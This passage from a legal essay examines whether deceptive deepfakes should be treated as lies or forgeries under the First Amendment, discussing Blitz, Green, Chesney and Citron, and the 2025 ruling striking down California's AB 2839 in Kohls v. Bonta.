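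This is persuasive about trials, but someone looking at her phone the night before an election has no judge, no cross-examination and no reason to spend hours on one clip. She can still ask whether the source is trustworthy and whether other sources confirm the story, two of the questions Diamantis and colleagues recommend. But a copied *Washington Post* page is designed to make her answer them wrongly. Their article therefore weakens the case for laws against fabricated footage more than the case for laws against forged newspapers.

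The article also reports an argument by the philosopher Regina Rini that would support Blitz. Rini thinks recordings discourage people from lying about public events, because they know a camera may have caught what happened. If recordings lose that effect, people may also have less reason to trust each other's word, and verbal reports would be a poor substitute for recordings. Diamantis and colleagues answer that people relied on testimony long before there were cameras. That is true, but people then seldom had to judge the word of so many strangers at once.

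Diamantis and colleagues also object that nobody can enforce a ban on fakes that nobody can detect. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If jurors can use context to decide that the dog owner's video is real, they can also use it to decide that a defendant's video is fake. That context might include his messages, the files on his computer or a receipt from a video service. A prosecutor would need to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and would often fail, but that is the usual difficulty of proving a crime.

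### Film, cheap speech and copyright

Under Blitz's proposal, speech would keep some protection even if it fell on the medium side of his line. The software that fabricates a news clip can also make special effects for a movie, and a movie deserves full protection. He worries that a government with broad power over image-altering technology would use that power to control how people tell stories.

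An intent requirement would protect most films, since a director who stages a riot isn't trying to persuade anyone that it happened. But somebody else can take a clip of the scene and post it as news. Under the narrow definition of forgery, the law could punish neither of them, because the director didn't intend to deceive and the person who posted the clip only added a false caption to images he hadn't made, as the Christian Times Newspaper did.

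A remaining caveat is that any such law could achieve little. In 1995 the law professor Eugene Volokh predicted that the internet would make speech cheap and that some of it would be less trustworthy, because people could reach the public without fact checkers or a reputation to protect. Tim Wu, another law professor, later added that with so much speech available, the hard part is getting anyone to listen. Blitz accepts that protecting the marks of a reliable source won't make people notice that source, and that government can't make them trust a journalist more than a conspiracy theorist.

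Blitz ends by comparing his proposal with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to get around the technical locks that film companies and other copyright owners had developed to stop people from copying their work. He wants government to support journalism and recordings in a similar way. Private people would go on working out how to tell reliable reports from unreliable ones, and the law would protect their methods from forgers. He notes that critics blame the Act for also blocking lawful uses of films and music, and he sees the same danger in his own proposal, because a law against imitating newspapers could easily cover a parody of one.

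The comparison suits some parts of the proposal better than others. A certificate for journalists would be much like a copyright lock, because someone would have created it for a purpose and a court could determine whether a given copy was genuine. The same is true of the digital signatures that some cameras now attach to their footage. But nobody designed the ordinary look of video as a safeguard, so someone who fabricates a clip of the Ohio warehouse doesn't bypass one. The copyright model therefore supports a law against forging credentials, which would be narrower than what Blitz proposes and easier for courts to apply.

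Such a law would also have gaps. Diamantis and colleagues point out that a forger can play a fake on one screen and film it with a second device. If that device is a camera that signs its footage, the signature and the recording will both be genuine, but the footage will be of a screen. The forger then only has to say that it shows a warehouse in Ohio.

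## How scholars and courts have answered the question since 2018

Since Blitz's essay, legal argument about deepfakes has largely been about whether they are more like lies or forgeries. If deceptive deepfakes are treated as lies, *Alvarez* protects them unless they cause legally cognizable harm or a law against them survives strict scrutiny, whereas government may be able to act against forgeries for the deception alone. Scholars have argued for both views. In 2025, a federal judge ruling on a California election law treated deepfakes as lies, but California had already agreed that strict scrutiny applied.

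### Green's ban on counterfeit candidates

Rebecca Green, an election law scholar at William & Mary Law School, cites Blitz's essay in *Counterfeit Campaign Speech* (2019) for the difference between a counterfeit and ordinary fake news. She calls his argument for acting against faked news in general "artful". Her own proposal is much narrower and covers only material that falsely appears to come from a candidate.

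She would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture fake images, audio or other material of an identifiable candidate, with intent to deceive voters and distort the election, if it were released within a set number of days before the vote. She counts a deepfaked speech, a hijacked Twitter account and a fake campaign website as counterfeits, but not a fabricated riot or a doctored picture of the candidate's car outside a motel. The ban would not cover either of Blitz's main examples, because the story about the Ohio ballots did not attribute false words to a candidate, and the Internet Research Agency posed as a state party rather than a candidate.

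Green defends the ban by comparing counterfeit campaign speech to a hypothetical based on *Alvarez*. Suppose Alvarez had not merely bragged but had added his own name to the online database of medal winners that Kennedy suggested. Green argues that he would have no right to falsify the record, and she thinks nobody has a right to falsify the recordings by which voters judge a candidate. As with the copied newspaper page in Blitz's proposal, a court could decide whether someone had faked the material without deciding whether its words were true.

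That would avoid the problem that led a court to strike down Ohio's law against false campaign statements in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). An anti-abortion group wanted to put up a billboard accusing a candidate who had voted for the Affordable Care Act of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". Deciding whether the accusation was false meant taking a side in a political argument, which usually isn't necessary when deciding whether a candidate gave a particular speech.

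The database comparison is weaker than Green suggests. Faking a government database is close to impersonating the government, and every opinion in *Alvarez* accepted that the law could punish such impersonation. Recordings of a candidate, by contrast, come from many people, most of them private, and nobody vouches for the whole collection. Green also argues, as a fallback, that a narrow ban would survive First Amendment scrutiny because faked speeches do specific harm to voters, candidates and elections. This argument is probably safer because it needs no new exception, but a state would have to prove the harm.

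Green also has trouble saying what counts as a counterfeit. If a candidate says, "I don't believe we should get rid of all immigrants!" and an opponent cuts "I don't believe," Green would leave the clip out of the ban because reporters can find the full speech. Yet she would include a video like the one that slowed down Nancy Pelosi's speech to make her seem drunk, if it targeted a candidate, even though people could find that original too. The difference may be that slowing a recording changes how the speaker sounds while cutting it only removes words, but the clipped sentence is arguably more deceptive.

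Green admits that prosecutors would struggle to find anonymous or foreign forgers, and that a fake released just before an election could do damage before anyone acted. She considers letting candidates demand that platforms remove a fake immediately, as copyright owners can with pirated films, but political opponents could abuse such a rule. Texas adopted a ban with some of the same features, making it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the vote.

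Blitz commented on a draft of Green's article in February 2019 and suggested requiring a disclaimer instead of banning the fakes. Green kept the ban but exempted fakes that carry a clear label.

### Blitz's second attempt

Blitz gave disclaimers a much larger role in his 2020 article on deepfakes. The article opens with another variation on *Alvarez*, in which Alvarez makes a fake video of President Reagan praising his bravery and placing the medal around his neck. Alvarez puts the clip among genuine footage of other award ceremonies so that viewers who recognize the real winners will trust his clip too.

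Blitz argues that the First Amendment should not protect this video as it protected the boast. He draws on a distinction from philosophy between testimonial beliefs, which a person holds because someone told her so, and non-testimonial beliefs, which rest on something else, such as what she sees or what an instrument shows. A passenger's belief that she has landed in Chicago is testimonial if she holds it because the pilot announced it, and non-testimonial if she holds it because she saw the skyline and checked her phone's location. Alvarez's boast is testimony, but his video looks like a camera's record, so viewers think they are seeing the ceremony for themselves. Blitz calls a fake of this kind a "non-testimonial falsehood".

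Blitz gives two reasons for protecting faked evidence less than ordinary lies. First, speakers need control over their own words, but that doesn't entitle them to control all the other evidence about them. Second, as he had argued in 2018, listeners need something to check a liar's words against. Blitz points out that the official database of medal winners, which Breyer favored too, would be useless for exposing liars if they had a right to fake it.

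This shows that the First Amendment leaves some forged evidence unprotected, but a deepfake may be different. In 2002, a couple arriving at a Las Vegas hotel found what looked like a murder victim in their room, a prank for an MTV show. Blitz reasons that the fake corpse was probably not speech, because the couple did not take it for anyone's message. But people post videos to tell others something. Someone who shares fabricated footage of the Ohio warehouse is making an accusation as well as faking a record. Blitz replies that using a staged crime scene to support an accusation would not give the speaker a right to stage it.

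Two federal appeals courts had already disagreed about a simpler version of the problem, whether the First Amendment allows a law against wearing unearned military medals. In *United States v. Hamilton* (2012), the Fourth Circuit upheld the law, reasoning that speech "may not effectively counter that which a person sees". In *United States v. Swisher* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that wearing a medal conveys a message and that the First Amendment protects the message even if it is false. Blitz sides with the Fourth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial judges in California, where the case about election deepfakes later arose.

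Blitz's 2020 article is much bolder than his tentative 2018 essay. In it, he argues that deceptive deepfakes are "largely outside the scope of First Amendment protection". He thinks that if a law only stops people from passing off deepfakes as genuine footage, and doesn't restrict art or argument, the First Amendment may only forbid officials from choosing their targets by viewpoint.

Where deception and expression are harder to separate, Blitz would apply intermediate scrutiny even on matters of public concern, where Breyer would often have applied strict scrutiny to lies. Blitz expects bans to be the least likely to survive his test and labeling rules to be more likely. Even a labeling rule might fail if people could easily detect the fakes themselves. His 2018 idea of protecting private marks of authenticity would then remain as an option.

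The new distinction helps with two cases that were difficult for the original proposal. The man who invents a vivid eyewitness account of a riot is giving testimony, so he keeps his protection however elaborate his story. The false caption on the photograph of British ballot boxes is also testimony. This answer is more principled than the essay's, but a law based on the distinction could not cover that caption.

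Blitz's line is least secure on social media, where he concedes that one could plausibly argue nobody should treat a video as a neutral record. If viewers came to agree, a deepfake would work much like testimony. He responds by comparing the problem to Fourth Amendment limits on police searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they use a thermal imager from the street to detect activity inside a home. The ruling preserved some of the privacy that walls had given people, and Blitz wants courts to preserve people's reliance on recordings in a similar way. But his proposal would give the government more power over what people publish, whereas *Kyllo* restrained the government. He notes that courts have also sometimes adjusted Fourth Amendment rules in favor of the police.

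### The case for treating deepfakes as lies

Blitz acknowledges that other scholars often assume a visual lie should have the same protection as a verbal one. Chesney and Citron did so in *Deep Fakes* (2019), where they treated deepfakes as intentionally false statements and applied *Alvarez* to them. They concluded that the First Amendment seems to rule out a sweeping ban but leaves "considerable room for carefully tailored prohibitions" of some deepfakes made to do harm.

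In many cases Chesney and Citron's approach would produce the same result as Blitz's theory. Both could let government punish a fake missile attack that caused panic, and both would protect a film's special effects. The results differ in cases like the fabricated warehouse footage, which accuses nobody in particular. Chesney and Citron look for the kind of harm that justifies restricting speech, while Blitz would sometimes let government require a label without proof of any material harm.

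Chesney and Citron also fear that officials who dislike unpopular views would enforce the law selectively, since a deepfake maker's intent is often unclear. Blitz replies that people with opposing politics can agree on whether a video came from a camera, much as they can agree on whether a Picasso is a forgery. That is a good answer about authenticity when the technical evidence is clear, but it doesn't settle intent, because a viewer's politics could easily affect whether she thinks a mocking video was meant to fool anyone.

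Cass Sunstein, a law professor whose work Blitz discusses, takes a position between the two. He would require serious harm that government could not avoid by restricting speech less, but more kinds of harm would count than under *Alvarez*. He thinks deepfakes are more credible than words because they look like proof of what they show, so government might have reason to regulate a fake video even if it had none to regulate the same claim in writing.

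Schroeder (2020), a journalism professor who compares American and European law, looks for ways to limit deepfakes that threaten democratic discourse. He would allow limits on deepfakes that damage the flow of information, but not on parody or comment. Blitz calls this view somewhat similar to his own, but that is not evidence that Schroeder took it from the 2018 essay.

### *Kohls v. Bonta*

In 2024, California's legislature adopted a definition close to Blitz's idea of a forged record. The law, AB 2839, applied to election-related audio and visual media that someone had intentionally created or altered by digital means so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It covered fakes of candidates that were likely to harm their reputations or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials, ballots and voting equipment that were likely to falsely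 undermine confidence in a result. It could easily have covered fabricated footage of fake ballots in a California warehouse.

The challenge came from Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement, labeled as parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed AB 2839 that September. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its web page *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that it sued minutes later. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later joined the case.

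On August 29, 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the challengers in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*. He barred the state from enforcing AB 2839 against them, but not against others.

#### Where the ruling rejects the forgery argument

California argued that AB 2839 regulated only media that purported to be an authentic record of real events. Mendez did not think this exempted the law from the usual rules, because it still singled out speech by its topic and by whether it was true. The law also went beyond fraud, because it did not require that anyone rely on the fake or suffer an injury. The state replied that an intent to deceive voters and manipulate their votes was harm enough. Mendez answered that *Alvarez* protects even knowing falsehoods.

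This contradicts Blitz's suggestion that tricking an audience with a forged record may sometimes be enough by itself. Mendez also wrote that new media deserve the same protection as old ones, and ended with Justice Jackson's remark about the watchman for truth, which Blitz uses to argue for protecting recordings.

Mendez did not have to consider Blitz's milder test, however, because California agreed that at least strict scrutiny applied. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), which supported the state, had suggested that AB 2839 might resemble laws against impersonating officials. Mendez replied that the center itself had conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly", so he did not decide whether a narrower law could rely on the comparison. He did not cite Blitz's essay, and the statute's resemblance to the essay does not show that California's legislators had read it.

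The ruling on counterspeech depends more on evidence. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The state's examples included robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that urged people not to vote, in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The state's expert said political deepfakes were "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, corrections that users write on the social network X, and to X's chatbot Grok. Mendez found that California had not shown such alternatives would fail.

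A state with stronger evidence might win on this point. Someone has to recognize a fake before anyone can correct it, and Shykula and colleagues found that both viewers and detection programs often miss fakes. Blitz's factual claim about forgeries therefore remains open, even though the judge rejected the legal conclusion he draws from it.

#### Where it concerns this law

Mendez's other objections were to the way California had written the law, and a legislature could avoid several of them while still treating deepfakes as forgeries:

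- AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate or lowered confidence in an election, but not fakes that helped. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination. Green's ban would cover flattering fakes too, because it depends on an intent to deceive voters.
- Anyone who received a fake could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it. Mendez feared that malicious lawsuits would discourage protected speech.
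- Nobody could reliably say what would harm a candidate's "electoral prospects". A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and alienate other voters. California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video.
- Parody was legal only with a disclaimer, which in many cases would have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that it would "kill the joke".

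He suggested several narrower laws, none of which would treat the forgery itself as the wrong. California could punish false speech that actually interfered with voters, punish false statements about when, where and how to vote, or let only the candidates who suffered harm sue.

Kohls's video was also a poor test of the forgery argument, since he had labeled it as parody. California argued that the law did not apply to parody because parody does not purport to be an authentic record. Mendez replied that ordinary people had mistaken the challengers' videos for real ones. The statutory definition depended on how a video would look to a reasonable person, so a parody could still violate the law. Green's ban would probably not have covered Kohls's video because it requires intent to deceive and exempts clearly labeled fakes.

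The part of the ruling about labels is a more serious problem for Blitz, because he thinks labeling rules are the most likely to survive. Mendez held that a law compelling disclosures outside commercial speech must pass strict scrutiny, even if it only requires people to state facts. The election law scholar Richard Hasen had proposed making large platforms label altered videos under the more lenient rule the Supreme Court applies to factual disclosures by advertisers. Blitz, who anticipated the difficulty, doubted that a political video becomes commercial speech because a company hosts it. He relied instead on his claim that a deceptive deepfake is not fully speech. If courts reject that claim, a law requiring his labels would have to pass strict scrutiny, as AB 2839 failed to do.

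Mendez objected that the law required labels on parody and on candidates' fakes of themselves, but not on deceptive fakes generally. A shorter label for all realistic fakes would answer that objection and some of his concern about the burden, though he did not say it would be constitutional.

### The appeal and the other states

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 (No. 25-6138), but the appeal appears to concern a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to take down deceptive election content after complaints. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, reports that the trial court permanently blocked AB 2655 for treating platforms as publishers of their users' posts, which a federal statute, Section 230, generally forbids. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the challengers also make First Amendment arguments about political speech and platforms'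 freedom to moderate content. If the Ninth Circuit decides the case under Section 230, it won't need to decide whether a deepfake is a lie or a forgery. The institute's page listed no decision as of August 2026, and a news search found none.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law in a similar case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in September 2024. Two years later, Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled for a political action committee accused under another new election deepfake law. She found that the law violated the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, 2026).
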